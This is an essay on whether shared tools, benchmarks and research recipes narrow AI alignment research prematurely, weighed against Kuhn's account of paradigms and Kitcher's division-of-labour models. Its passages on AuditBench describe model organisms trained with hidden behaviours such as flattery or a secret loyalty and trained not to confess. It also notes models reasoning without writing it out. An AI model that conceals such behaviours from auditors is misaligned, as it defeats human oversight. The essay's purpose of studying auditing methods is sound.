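# Whether standard tools and recipes narrow alignment research prematurely

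## The charge that standard tools narrow alignment research

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. For example, the AI company Anthropic says on its *Alignment* page that its staff develop methods and datasets for training its Claude models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and test whether the models stay that way under a broad range of circumstances. Universities, government institutes and independent groups do similar work.

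Alignment researchers increasingly share software, methods, test tasks and training courses. Sharing saves labour and lets one group check another's results. Critics charge that it also draws researchers toward whatever is easy to run and score, and that this has narrowed the field too early. Some defenders cite the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who argued that narrowing is how a science makes progress. Most of the jargon in this dispute comes from work on reading a model's internals and testing its behaviour.

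### Reading internals and testing behaviour

As a language model processes text, each layer of its network produces intermediate numbers called activations. To find out whether a model registers that a request is harmful, researchers can collect requests, label each as harmful or harmless, record the activations each one produces, and train a small classifier to predict the label from the activations. This classifier is called a probe. Probes are fairly simple to build, but they find only concepts that somebody thought to label. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) add in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a successful probe shows only a correlation, since the network may not use the concept at all.

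A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope each item is a concept people can understand, including ones nobody thought to look for.

Work of this kind has become more pressing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that one of Anthropic's newest models is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People who read only a model's outputs may therefore catch less.

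Researchers can test a model's behaviour without access to its activations, by putting it in various situations and scoring what it does. But nobody has a full list of a real model's flaws, so nobody can say how many a test has missed. Researchers get around this with model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. (Interpretability researchers also use the phrase for a standard network that many groups study, as biologists study fruit flies.) In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 model organisms, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any were right.

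With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Ordinary chat is the simplest reasonable method, so this result is the baseline a new method must beat. The best tool, which uses an auxiliary model to write many varied passages for the target model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model in the set.

AuditBench is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models or methods. Its score measures success at finding flaws that someone planted, and researchers use it as a proxy for success at finding flaws that arise unplanned in training. Sheshadri and colleagues found a smaller gap of this kind while developing their tools. Full runs of the agent took too many resources to repeat for every design decision, so they refined the tools against a quick proxy, whether a tool's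 output was informative about the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well in tests without the agent then failed to help it, because the agent underused them, could not separate signal from noise, or never turned the evidence into a guess.

A harness is software that runs a model through set tasks and scores the result. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026) calls the benchmark the "what" of evaluation and the harness the "how". In Inspect, a harness from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a test consists of a dataset, a solver (the steps the model takes to reach an answer) and a scorer. One item in a sample dataset describes Chloe moving some boots from a bathtub to a pantry and asks where they were at the beginning; the target answer is "bathtub". *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) explains that another harness, lm-eval, has a common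 programming interface for all its tests and three core types of request that a test can make to a model. People who work through a harness can run a task only after somebody has written it in the harness's format.

A recipe is a standard sequence of research steps (model, method, dataset, metric) that others can reuse with small changes. Sharkey and colleagues describe one called circuit discovery. The researcher picks a task that a model can perform and a dataset for it, and treats the network as a graph of connected components. The researcher finds which components matter for the task by swapping in activations from other inputs, then guesses what each one does and tests the guess. The last step is to score how closely the resulting circuit reproduces the behaviour of the whole network. Another researcher can change the task and keep the rest of the recipe.

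Sharkey and colleagues see a bias in this recipe's results, because researchers deliberately chose tasks that were simple to define and study, and attempts on arbitrary circuits have gone less well. They call the problem "Streetlight Interpretability", after the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

### Five premises

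The full charge is that the narrowing is premature. It needs five premises:

1. Shared tools and recipes concentrate researchers' effort.
2. They concentrate it on what is easy to run and score.
3. What is easy to score differs from what matters for safety.
4. Researchers cannot recover the neglected work in time.
5. The concentration came before there was evidence to justify it.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) sorted the papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025 and found 2,182 on AI safety, a category that includes alignment and misuse prevention. The safety papers are concentrated in a few areas, with interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to expose its failures) and alignment training making up 72% of them. Automated metrics appear in 93.8% of the safety papers, compared with 68.5% of papers on AI ethics, and about 1% of the safety papers study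 people. Only 14 are mainly about scheming and deception by AI systems, and three are mainly about model organisms.

These figures support the charge less than they seem to. Language models sorted the papers from their titles and abstracts, and the corpus leaves out workshops, preprints and industry reports. Silva also counts general interpretability as safety research even when it concerns toy models, which enlarges the largest category. The mix of topics shifted during the period from understanding models toward attacking and constraining them, so the large combined share for three topics does not show that any one of them grew steadily. The count also doesn't link the pattern to shared tools, and the preferences of conference reviewers could have produced it too.

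Researchers can drift toward easy work without sharing tools. *The Field of AI Alignment*, a polemical essay, explains the drift with two imaginary newcomers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, roughly the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. She learns why the problem is hard, sees that she is making no progress and leaves for technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, and has some toy results after a few months. Funders can see that Bob has produced something but cannot easily tell whether it matters, so he stays. If this happens across a field, most people end up on easy problems. The essay gives no data for this account, and it grants that the easy problems may turn out to be the right ones.

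Shared tools can also concentrate effort on work that used to be hard to score, which is hardly the kind of concentration critics have in mind. Before AuditBench, researchers who wanted to compare ways of finding hidden flaws had only a handful of suitable models. Now that 56 are available, more researchers may take up the problem.

Even if the first two premises hold, and researchers gather around a few tools and do what the tools make easy, the field may not have narrowed prematurely. Narrowing is premature when convergence (a growing share of a field's effort going to fewer methods or problems) goes further than the evidence for the favoured approach justifies and is hard to reverse. Neither condition follows from the first two premises. If the scores track safety well, the field is being efficient. If they track it badly but people could pick up the neglected work within a year, the loss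 is small. And if strong evidence favoured the popular approach when researchers adopted it, the choice was reasonable even if it ends badly.

Some scores measure what matters better than others. There is direct evidence of a gap for SAEs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that random baselines remained competitive with fully trained SAEs on four key metrics, so a good result on those metrics is weak evidence that an SAE has found meaningful concepts. Rare failures are a more general problem. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts the average-case metrics that dominate AI evaluation with aerospace design, where engineers aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. A model that fails badly in one conversation out of 10,000 would show no such failures on a 1,000-item benchmark about nine times in ten.

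evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most current language models pretty well aligned but worries about future ones, and a good score today does little to settle that worry. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, agrees that it is hard to measure whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models, but still wants more benchmarks. AI systems could then take over the work that has a clear score, leaving people more time to build threat models and design new metrics. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, says that designing benchmarks and metrics is often the hardest part of empirical alignment research, which suggests that the time would be well spent. One can therefore accept that a model can score well without being safe and still reject the critics' conclusion.

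The premise about recovering neglected work is a forecast. Halberstadt (2026), in *Why I support prosaic alignment*, defends work on systems like today's with methods like today's, but doubts that those methods will carry over to superintelligence. Halberstadt supports this work on the grounds that an AI aligned only by such methods has already proved the Riemann hypothesis, so a somewhat later one may also be able to solve the theory of alignment. If so, the field could neglect theory for years and lose little.

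Halberstadt wants people to verify whatever the AI gives them, but no check exists for a proposed solution to alignment that is comparable to a computer's line-by-line check of a mathematical proof. Halberstadt also leaves today's theorists the job of breaking alignment down into concrete mathematical questions. That work itself has no obvious score, and if too few people do it now, the later AI may not have the right questions to answer.

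The last premise is historical, so testing it means finding out what evidence researchers had when they converged on a method. Critics usually point to SAEs, which much of interpretability took up quickly from 2023 and which leading laboratories later scaled back. How a method later performed is a separate matter, because a field can converge on thin evidence and be lucky, or converge on good evidence and still lose something it can't recover.

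### Sharing a tool, a method or a problem

Complaints about standardisation often run together three things that need not occur together.

Standardising a tool means many researchers use the same software or materials. For example, two groups can run their tests in Inspect, which AISI released as open-source software in May 2024, while studying different questions with different techniques.

Research groups converge on a method when more and more of them choose the same technique. In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues described sparse dictionary learning, which includes sparse autoencoders (SAEs), as the most popular set of unsupervised methods for breaking a network's workings into parts. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* that an SAE's built-in assumptions bias it toward a subset of the concepts in a model's activations. If every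 group uses the same SAE design, they are all likely to miss the same concepts.

Researchers converge on a problem when they come to agree on what needs solving, even if their techniques differ. Ten years ago the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked how to align an advanced AI that people had built without any fundamentally new idea about intelligence. Morgan S (2026), in *Prosaic AI alignment*, writes that this became more or less the standard way of thinking in the field, even where people had forgotten the original arguments. Those arguments may still have been good, so this does not by itself show that the field converged without reasons. Researchers who accept Christiano's framing still use very different techniques, from training methods to probes to audits.

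Evidence for one of these is only weak evidence for the others. Silva counted 761 interpretability papers, but that total does not show how many used SAEs, and a count of Inspect's users would not show that any of them had changed their question. A shared tool can even make researchers less likely to converge on one method. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 13 tool configurations on the same set of models and found that SAEs, though popular, barely helped the agent. That result would have been much harder to get if each group had tested its favourite method on examples it chose itself.

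## Kuhn's argument that narrowing makes science productive

Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian whom some defenders of convergence cite, developed his case for narrowing in response to a popular view of creativity. According to IAI's *Thomas Kuhn and why radicals need tradition*, the psychologist J. P. Guilford complained in 1950 that mass education stresses conformity and so discourages creative personalities. In "The Essential Tension", a paper for a 1959 conference on creative scientific talent, Kuhn answered that scientists also need convergent thinking, and that focused work inside a tradition eventually breaks it. He returned to the point in "The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research", a 1961 lecture published in 1963, and gave the full argument in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962).

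### From a shared achievement to its overthrow

Kuhn's most detailed example is electricity. *The Route to Normal Science*, the book's second chapter, describes the early eighteenth century, when there were almost as many theories of electricity as there were important experimenters. Some took attraction as the basic effect and explained repulsion as mechanical rebound. Others treated attraction and repulsion as equally basic, but could explain only the simplest cases of conduction. A third group thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors, which explained conduction but made attraction and repulsion hard to explain. Every writer had to argue for the foundations of the field from scratch, and often wrote as much in response to the other schools as about nature.

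Kuhn says that when scientists don't agree on which facts matter, all facts look equally relevant, and people collect the ones that are easiest to get. Early writers on electricity almost never mentioned that chaff drawn to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again, because the bounce seemed mechanical. On Kuhn's account, researchers who share no approach also stay where results are easy to get, which complicates the complaint that shared recipes keep researchers searching under the streetlight.

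Theorists who thought electricity was a fluid tried to bottle it. An experimenter would hold a glass vial of water in one hand, charge the water from an electrostatic generator, then touch the water with the free hand and get a severe shock. These trials led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's success in explaining the jar was the best argument for his theory, and most electricians of the next generation adopted it, although it still could not explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other.

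Franklin's work is an example of what Kuhn called a paradigm, a concrete achievement that a research community takes as its model for further work, accepting the commitments that come with it. The achievement has to be impressive enough to draw people away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do. Researchers then solve puzzles within the accepted paradigm, which Kuhn called normal science.

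Kuhn argues that narrowing also leads to the paradigm's overthrow. Scientists who agree on the basics can concentrate on details. This detailed work gives them precise expectations, which they need in order to notice when nature departs from them. If they find enough departures they can't explain, they eventually replace the paradigm.

Coulomb's law shows how agreement on basics can help research. Earlier researchers who measured electrical forces with ordinary pan balances found no simple regularity. Coulomb built special apparatus to measure the force between point charges because researchers had already accepted that every particle of electric fluid acts on every other at a distance. Someone surveying electrical effects without that assumption would have had little reason to build the apparatus.

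Commitment also keeps scientists from abandoning a good theory too early. For about sixty years after Newton published his laws, nobody could derive the observed motion of the moon from them. Some suggested changing the inverse-square law of gravity at short distances. Others kept working with the original law, and in 1750 one of them worked out the mathematics needed to derive the motion from it.

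To show how expectations affect discovery, Kuhn uses an experiment by the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman. They showed people playing cards one at a time, for longer and longer, and included some impossible ones, such as a red six of spades. At first people named the impossible cards as ordinary ones without hesitating. With more time they sensed that something was wrong, and most eventually saw what it was. But even when people saw the cards for forty times as long as they needed to recognize normal ones, they misidentified more than 10% of the impossible cards.

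Kuhn's point is that a red six of spades is strange only to someone who knows that spades are normally black. But the experiment did not include people who had never seen playing cards, so it is better evidence that expectations delay recognizing an anomaly than that they make recognizing it possible.

Kuhn admits that standard tests can delay a discovery in the same way. In the 1770s Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier each tested the gas we call oxygen with a standard procedure for measuring the "goodness" of air. They mixed two volumes of the gas with one of nitric oxide, shook the mixture over water and measured what was left. Ordinary air left one volume. The new gas left nearly the same amount, so both men took it for a form of air. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide and found almost nothing left. The procedure was in effect a benchmark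 with one fixed setting, at which oxygen and air gave similar results. Nuclear fission was also hard to recognise, partly because chemists chose tests aimed at the heavy elements they expected to find after bombarding uranium. Kuhn still thought research without standard tests was inconceivable.

The last step in Kuhn's argument is the overthrow of the paradigm. Because scientists resist changing a paradigm, small discrepancies don't distract them, and the anomalies that survive their efforts are fundamental. Kuhn's main example is Ptolemy's astronomy, which placed the earth at the centre and built planetary motion out of circles. Astronomers could always remove a given error by adjusting the circles, but the system's complexity grew much faster than its accuracy, and correcting an error in one place tended to produce one elsewhere. By the early sixteenth century, many of Europe's best astronomers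 recognised that the system was failing on the problems it was meant to solve.

Kuhn says this mechanism ensures that scientists relax their restrictions once a paradigm stops working. He doesn't say how long this takes, and some thirteen centuries separate Ptolemy from Copernicus. Kuhn blames part of that delay on interruptions to the tradition and the lack of printing. Someone who thinks alignment researchers have only a few years to recover neglected work can accept Kuhn's argument and still worry about narrowing.

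### How students learn a paradigm

Kuhn thought that scientists learn a paradigm mainly from solved problems, which he later called exemplars. A student of Newtonian mechanics learns what "force" and "mass" mean more by using them to solve problems than by reading textbook definitions. According to Schindler's *Normal Science*, "The Essential Tension" describes students working on exercises very close in method and substance to ones the textbook has already solved, and trying their own research only when they reach the doctorate. Kuhn says explicitly that students accept theories on the authority of teacher and text, not because of the evidence.

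People trained this way pick up standards they may never put into words. Kuhn tells of an investigator who asked two eminent scientists, a physicist and a chemist, whether a single atom of helium is a molecule. Without hesitation, the chemist said yes, because helium behaves like one in the kinetic theory of gases, and the physicist said no, because it shows no molecular spectrum. Two alignment researchers who learned from different worked examples might disagree just as confidently about whether a model is deceptive.

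A research recipe looks much like an exemplar. In grammar, a paradigm is a pattern to copy, so a student who can conjugate one Latin verb can conjugate hundreds. Kuhn says scientists rarely just copy a paradigm. They work out what it means under new or stricter conditions, as judges do with a precedent. Running circuit discovery on one more simple task is copying in this sense, while testing whether the method still works on a task that wasn't chosen for its simplicity is closer to normal science.

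### What a paradigm has to achieve first

Kuhn says that an approach becomes a paradigm by doing better than its rivals on a few problems that people in the field already regard as acute. Both sides of the alignment dispute often leave out this condition. Franklin won over other electricians by explaining the Leyden jar, which had given several of them a painful shock, better than the other schools could. He did not persuade them to adopt common terms or a common test for the sake of order.

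Schindler uses this condition to defend Kuhn. Many philosophers read Kuhn as saying that normal scientists are dogmatic and that their dogmatism is useful. Schindler argues that these scientists have good reasons for their commitment to the paradigm. It has already solved problems its rivals could not, which is evidence that it will solve more, and abandoning it is pointless while no better option exists. Kuhn himself, in a reply to his critics, denied that his argument lets scientists choose any theory they like as long as they agree on it and enforce the choice.

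Kuhn also seems to have regretted the word "dogma". According to Schindler, he refused to let anyone reprint the 1963 paper, and would attend a 1965 colloquium only if the organisers removed "Dogma" from the title of his session. Schindler perhaps makes Kuhn's view sound milder than it was, since Kuhn also wrote that normal scientists are often intolerant of new theories. But Kuhn's own words give good support to the point about earned commitment.

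So Kuhn's defence does not cover a convention that lacks such an achievement. Researchers may adopt a method because the code is free, because a course teaches it or because reviewers expect it. Each of these can give them a shared method without giving them a reason to expect it to solve the field's problems. A field's journals, societies and courses don't show that it has a paradigm either. Kuhn noticed that these usually appeared when a science first accepted a paradigm, but he made an exception for fields such as medicine and technology, which exist to meet an outside need. He added that these institutions had since acquired a prestige of their own.

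A convention may still be worth having for reasons other than Kuhn's. AuditBench, for instance, lets researchers compare rival tools on the same models, which is a good reason to share it. Kuhn's mechanism requires both a precise score and a precise expectation of what that score should be, so that a bad result counts against something people believed.

Demanding too much success before allowing any convergence would be a mistake, though. Kuhn says that a new paradigm's success is at first largely a promise, visible in a few incomplete examples. Franklin's theory would have failed a test that required it to explain every known effect. How much success is enough is a matter of judgement, but Kuhn does rule out converging on a paradigm that has had no success its rivals would recognise.

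### Popper, Feyerabend and Lakatos

Kuhn's critics met him at that 1965 colloquium in London, and Lakatos and Musgrave (1970) published the papers as *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*. The philosopher Karl Popper, who chaired the discussion, agreed that normal science exists but thought it a danger to science and even to civilisation. He felt sorry for the normal scientist, who he thought had been badly taught and applied a technique without asking why. Popper recalled the physicist Philipp Frank complaining, around 1933, that most of his engineering students wanted only facts they could apply with a good conscience, and that problematic theories made them uneasy. Popper also disputed Kuhn's account of history, arguing that at least three theories of matter had competed since antiquity, with constant and fruitful discussion between them.

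Kuhn had already offered a defence in the paper Popper was responding to, which opens the volume. He wrote that normal scientists constantly test their own guesses about how to solve a puzzle. When a guess fails, colleagues blame the scientist rather than the theory. Kuhn argued that philosophers constantly debate fundamentals, and that a field becomes a science when it gives up such debate.

Popper agreed with Kuhn that science needs some dogmatism, because people who give in to criticism too easily never find out how powerful their theories are. But he rejected the idea of a single dogma dominating for long periods. His example of theories of matter is evidence against Kuhn's claim that a mature science normally has one dominant theory, though it doesn't show that people who commit to a theory do worse work.

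Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher who thought science needs many competing theories, pointed out that Kuhn's account of science as puzzle-solving also fits safebreaking. A safebreaker uses established techniques on a problem with a known solution, and when he fails, his colleagues blame him rather than his tools. The safebreaker's aim is clearly money, but Feyerabend complained that Kuhn never discusses the aim of science and so cannot say whether normal science serves it.

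Feyerabend's main objection starts from Kuhn's claim that normal science is valuable because it leads to revolutions. Kuhn also held that scientists cannot refute a theory without an alternative, and that a rival theory magnifies the anomalies in the old one. Feyerabend therefore asked why scientists should wait for a crisis before developing rivals. He accepted that they should stick with a promising theory through serious difficulties, since a theory can improve and the evidence against it may be faulty. But he wanted other scientists to work on alternatives at the same time. His example was nineteenth-century physics, where mechanics, heat theory and electromagnetic theory were mutually incompatible and all flourished.

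Kuhn compares science to manufacturing, where a firm retools only when it has to because retooling is expensive. If everyone keeps starting again, nobody reaches the depth at which the revealing anomalies appear. This is a good argument against having every scientist switch often, but a weaker one against having several groups, each committed to its own approach. Kuhn himself says that thermodynamics came out of a collision between two existing theories, which required people to have developed both. Philosophers have since used formal models to study how a field should divide its effort between rival approaches.

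Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of mathematics and science who co-edited the volume, tried to keep the tenacity Kuhn defended while adding a test for when it has gone on too long. He applied the test to research programmes, which are series of theories that share a core their supporters protect from refutation. Protecting the core is reasonable as long as the programme keeps predicting new facts and some of those predictions prove correct. If its supporters only patch it after each surprise, the programme is degenerating. An alignment method would do well on this test if it led researchers to correctly predict model behaviour that rival methods gave no reason to expect.

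A Kuhnian can object that the verdict may come far too late. Copernicus published his system in 1543. It implied that the nearer stars should appear to shift slightly as the earth moves around the sun, and, as Schindler notes, nobody observed the shift until 1838. Anyone who had judged the system on that prediction in 1700 would have counted it as a failure. The objection weakens Lakatos's test as a rule for when to quit, but researchers can still ask his question during normal science, without waiting for a crisis.

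### Kuhn in the argument about alignment

Alignment researchers often call their field "preparadigmatic", meaning that it has no paradigm yet. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, has advised researchers in such a field to spend a lot of effort explaining how they frame the problem, so that a shared framing can eventually emerge. Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, thinks this misreads Kuhn. On Kwa's reading, a paradigm comes from somebody solving a problem that people with other approaches already thought important, not from people talking until they settle on an average of their views. He therefore recommends finding out which problems the other camps care about and working on those with one's own methods.

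Kwa is right about the text, but the advice is harder to follow in alignment than it was in electricity. Franklin's rivals could all feel the shock from a Leyden jar, whatever they thought caused it. Alignment researchers disagree about whether today's models can exhibit the problem they worry about. A theorist concerned with superintelligence might agree that a tool that finds every planted flaw in a current model is impressive, but still consider it irrelevant.

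Adam Shimi, who has written about alignment research methods, wants the field to have paradigms but argues against settling on a single one now. The sciences Kuhn described try to explain a phenomenon, such as electricity, whereas alignment researchers are trying to solve a problem, which Shimi describes as making AIs well-behaved. They could all study a basic concept such as agency and hope that a solution follows, but historically such progress has taken decades or centuries. Or they could define "AIs" and "well-behaved" now and make quick progress on a precise problem, but it may be the wrong one. Shimi would rather have several paradigms for each term and have researchers state which ones each proposed solution assumes.

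Kuhn's account of puzzles gives Shimi some support. A problem counts as a puzzle only if scientists can assume it has a solution, and Kuhn says that really pressing problems, such as a cure for cancer or a lasting peace, often don't qualify. He adds that a paradigm can insulate scientists from socially important problems that they cannot put in puzzle form, and he counts this as one reason normal science seems to move so fast. A physicist can leave lasting peace to others and still be a good physicist, but if alignment researchers set aside the parts of alignment that don't make good puzzles, they may be setting aside the reason the field exists. This seems to me the most serious limit on using Kuhn to defend narrowing in alignment research.

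Other alignment writers doubt that Kuhn's stages deserve much weight. They complain that the evidence for the stages comes from case studies in his book, and ask for a study that defines "paradigm" and "normal science" precisely and tests the theory on data from the 1960s onward. Defining the terms would take considerable work. In her paper for Lakatos and Musgrave's volume, Margaret Masterman, a computer scientist who admired Kuhn, counted at least twenty-one senses of "paradigm" in *Structure*.

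The historian L. Pearce Williams raised a similar doubt at the time, telling the colloquium that neither Kuhn nor Popper had enough evidence about what scientists actually do. His example was Michael Faraday, whose published papers on electricity from the 1830s look like perfect normal science, each step following from the last. But Faraday's diary, notes and letters show that he had been testing fundamental hypotheses about matter and force since 1821. A count of conference papers, like Silva's for AI safety, could miss the same kind of questioning, because researchers may publish the work that fits a standard recipe and leave their doubts about its foundations unpublished.

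## What makes a narrowing premature

Kuhn defended convergence on an approach that has already solved a problem supporters of rival approaches cared about, but he gave no measure of how much convergence a given success justifies. A narrowing is premature if it goes further than the evidence supports and is hard to reverse, so showing that one is premature requires such a measure.

The evidence has to discriminate between approaches, which means that researchers would be less likely to see it if a rival were better. A high score on a test that every method passes does not discriminate, and popularity usually doesn't either. The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, explains why with a bag of red and blue marbles. People take turns to draw three marbles in private and then announce which colour they think is more common in the bag. Suppose the first three people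 announce red, and the fourth draws two blues and a red. The first person must have drawn at least two reds, so the first and fourth draws together contain either three of each colour or four reds and two blues. That is enough for the fourth person to say red, and the second announcement makes red only slightly more likely. Everyone afterwards says red too, so the later announcements give almost no information about the marbles. Zollman reports that groups in laboratory experiments waste information in much the same way. Similarly, if research groups adopt a method because other groups use it, the twentieth adoption adds almost no evidence that the method is better than its rivals.

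A narrowing is harder to reverse when the people who understood the alternatives have left, the old software no longer runs and students never learned the other methods. How much this matters also depends on the time available. Alignment researchers who expect far more capable systems within a few years think their field can't lose a decade the way geology could.

### Hard cases

Suppose every group that looks for deception in AI models adopts one method because the code is free, and drops the others. Three years later, the method turns out to be the best available. On this definition the narrowing was still premature, because the researchers had no evidence at the time that the method was better, and a field that regularly chose this way would often end up with a worse one. The definition doesn't depend on the outcome because people most need the term while a field is converging, before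 anyone knows the outcome.

Suppose half a field takes up a new technique after a striking paper, spends six months finding that it is no better than the baseline, and goes back to what it was doing. These researchers adopted the technique before the evidence justified it, and they lost six months' work, though they learned something about it. This is a wasteful fad, but it isn't premature narrowing as long as the old projects are still there to return to.

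Researchers can also have good reasons to abandon an idea that turns out to be right. Philip Kitcher recalls in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that when Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift was debated in the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous demonstrations that the forces needed to move continents would be impossibly large. Continents do move, but if the arguments against Wegener were as good as they looked, the geologists who abandoned his theory did not narrow prematurely.

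A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift after most others had given it up, and Kitcher thinks geology was better off for it. The evidence could justify most geologists in abandoning drift without justifying all of them. So to say that a field has converged more than the evidence justifies, one needs some idea of what division of effort the evidence supports.

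### How strong the evidence has to be

Kitcher asks readers to imagine chemistry in 1787, when the evidence favours the old theory of combustion over Lavoisier's by 0.51 to 0.49. Then an experiment reverses the numbers. If every chemist follows the evidence, they all switch theories together, and at any time nobody is working on the other theory, though it is nearly as well supported. Each chemist acts sensibly, but someone in charge of chemistry as a whole would keep some people working on each theory.

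Kitcher accepts that a chemist can believe the better-supported theory while working on its rival, but he thinks this distinction between belief and pursuit doesn't explain why the chemist would work on the rival. A chemist who wants true beliefs and ignores what colleagues are doing has no reason to develop a theory that is probably false. The chemist has a reason only after seeing that enough other people are already working on the better-supported theory.

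He also works out when a field should commit everyone to one theory. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that the favourite and its rival are true, adding up to 1. Committing everyone to the favourite is worth u₁ if it is true and −u₁ if it is false. Dividing the field is worth a smaller amount, u₂, if the true theory then overcomes its known problems while the false one fails to, and nothing otherwise. Call the chance of that success p, and suppose there are enough people to give both theories a full trial. Dividing is then better whenever

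p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁.

For example, let p be 0.5 and let u₂ be half of u₁. If the favourite has a 60% chance of being true, the field should divide, since 0.25 is more than 0.2. If it has a 70% chance, the field should commit, since 0.25 is less than 0.4. The threshold is 62.5%. With these values, evidence can justify complete convergence long before it is conclusive, so critics who demand near-certainty first are asking for too much. If p were higher, or an early commitment less valuable, the field should stay divided longer.

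### Forty researchers and two methods

Kitcher has a simpler model for choosing between methods. A small example in the same style shows how a standard tool might change the choice.

Forty researchers can each work on method A or method B. With n people, A works with probability 0.6(1 − e^(−n/10)) and B with probability 0.3(1 − e^(−n/10)). Even with unlimited staff, A would have only a 60% chance of working and B a 30% chance. Ten people give a method 63% of its maximum chance, and forty give it 98%. The methods succeed or fail independently, so if their chances are a and b, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

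If all forty people work on A, the chance that something works is 58.9%. But the fortieth person on A adds only about a tenth of a percentage point, while the first person on B adds more than one. Moving people from A to B raises the chance until 26 are on A and 14 are on B. A then has a 55.5% chance of working and B has a 22.6% chance, and the chance that at least one works is 65.6%.

The right system of credit can lead people to B without anyone assigning them to it. Kitcher supposes that researchers want a prize, and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. With all 40 on A, each has a 1.47% chance of winning (58.9% divided by 40). The first to switch to B would have a 2.85% chance, despite using the worse method. In the example, people keep switching until 30 are on A and 10 are on B, when nobody gains by moving. The chance that at least one method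 works is then 65.2%, almost the best possible.

Science usually rewards whoever makes a discovery first. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explains this rule as a way of spreading resources among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. Rewarding only the first discoverer makes sense when a second success adds little, and it gives researchers a reason to leave a crowded programme.

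A standard tool can undo this arrangement. Suppose it makes papers on A easier to write and score, so that A earns twice as much credit, but leaves A's chance of working unchanged. With all forty on A, each person's expected credit is now worth a 2.95% chance at the original prize. The first person to try B would still get 2.85%, so everyone stays on A and the chance that something works falls back to 58.9%. Doubling is only just enough, since one person would still switch to B if the tool multiplied A's credit by 1.9.

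Now suppose that the tool doesn't affect credit and makes work on A twice as fast, replacing n/10 with n/5 in A's formula. Twenty people can then do what forty did before. The best split is now 20 people on each, which gives a 69.6% chance that something works, so a productive tool should free people to work on B.

However, they may not go. If users still share credit equally, 31 settle on A and 9 on B. Thirty people had nearly reached A's ceiling without the tool, so the speed-up hardly changes the credit each of them can expect, and it draws one more person to A.

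| Situation | People on A | People on B | Chance that something works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on A | 40 | 0 | 58.9% |
| Best split | 26 | 14 | 65.6% |
| Users of each method share its credit | 30 | 10 | 65.2% |
| A tool doubles the credit for A | 40 | 0 | 58.9% |
| A tool doubles A's speed, best split | 20 | 20 | 69.6% |
| A tool doubles A's speed, users share credit | 31 | 9 | 67.0% |

The shortfall from the best split is 0.4 points before the faster tool arrives and about 2.5 points afterwards. So even a tool that is a real advance and gets no unfair credit can leave the alternatives more understaffed.

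### Where the numbers come from

The fixed ceiling of 0.6 matters most. Extra people on A achieve little because A is close to that ceiling and more effort can't raise it. If the tool raised A's ceiling to 0.9 without speeding up work on A, the best split would be 35 to 5, and putting everyone on A would be less than half a percentage point worse. Much of the dispute about a particular tool therefore depends on whether it gets researchers to a known limit sooner or raises that limit. For example, software that trains sparse autoencoders faster would not remove the built-in bias that Hindupur and colleagues found, but a design with better assumptions might reduce it.

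The methods must also fail for different reasons. Kitcher simplified his algebra by assuming that the two methods could not both work, which makes the best split in the example 23 to 17. At the other extreme, it might be that B can work only if A can too. Everyone should then work on A, because B offers no protection if A can't work. A field that pursues five variants of one idea may therefore be less protected against failure than it appears.

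The formulas also imply that the first person on B contributes the most. Kitcher considers a second kind of method, in which a few people achieve very little and progress speeds up once there is a critical mass. Suppose A and B are both like this and each reaches its ceiling with fifteen people. If all forty people are on A, each has a 1.5% chance of the prize, while anyone who moved to B alone would have less than a 0.4% chance. Nobody moves, so the field's chance of success stays at 60%, although dividing the work could raise it to 72%. If six people moved together, each would have a 1.76% chance and no reason to return, and others would follow until the split was 27 to 13. Kitcher concludes that science may benefit from laboratory directors who can take a whole group with them. A funder willing to pay for six people at once could also bring about this move.

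His model also assumes that researchers know each method's chances. He defends this as a tidy version of the rough judgements scientists make anyway. The philosopher Jamie Shaw objects that models like Kitcher's and Strevens's assume people can predict the content of future research, and suggests distributing funding by lottery instead. In the example, uncertainty about B's ceiling would probably strengthen the case for a split, because a few people working on B might discover that its real ceiling is 0.8, and the calculation leaves out the value of that discovery.

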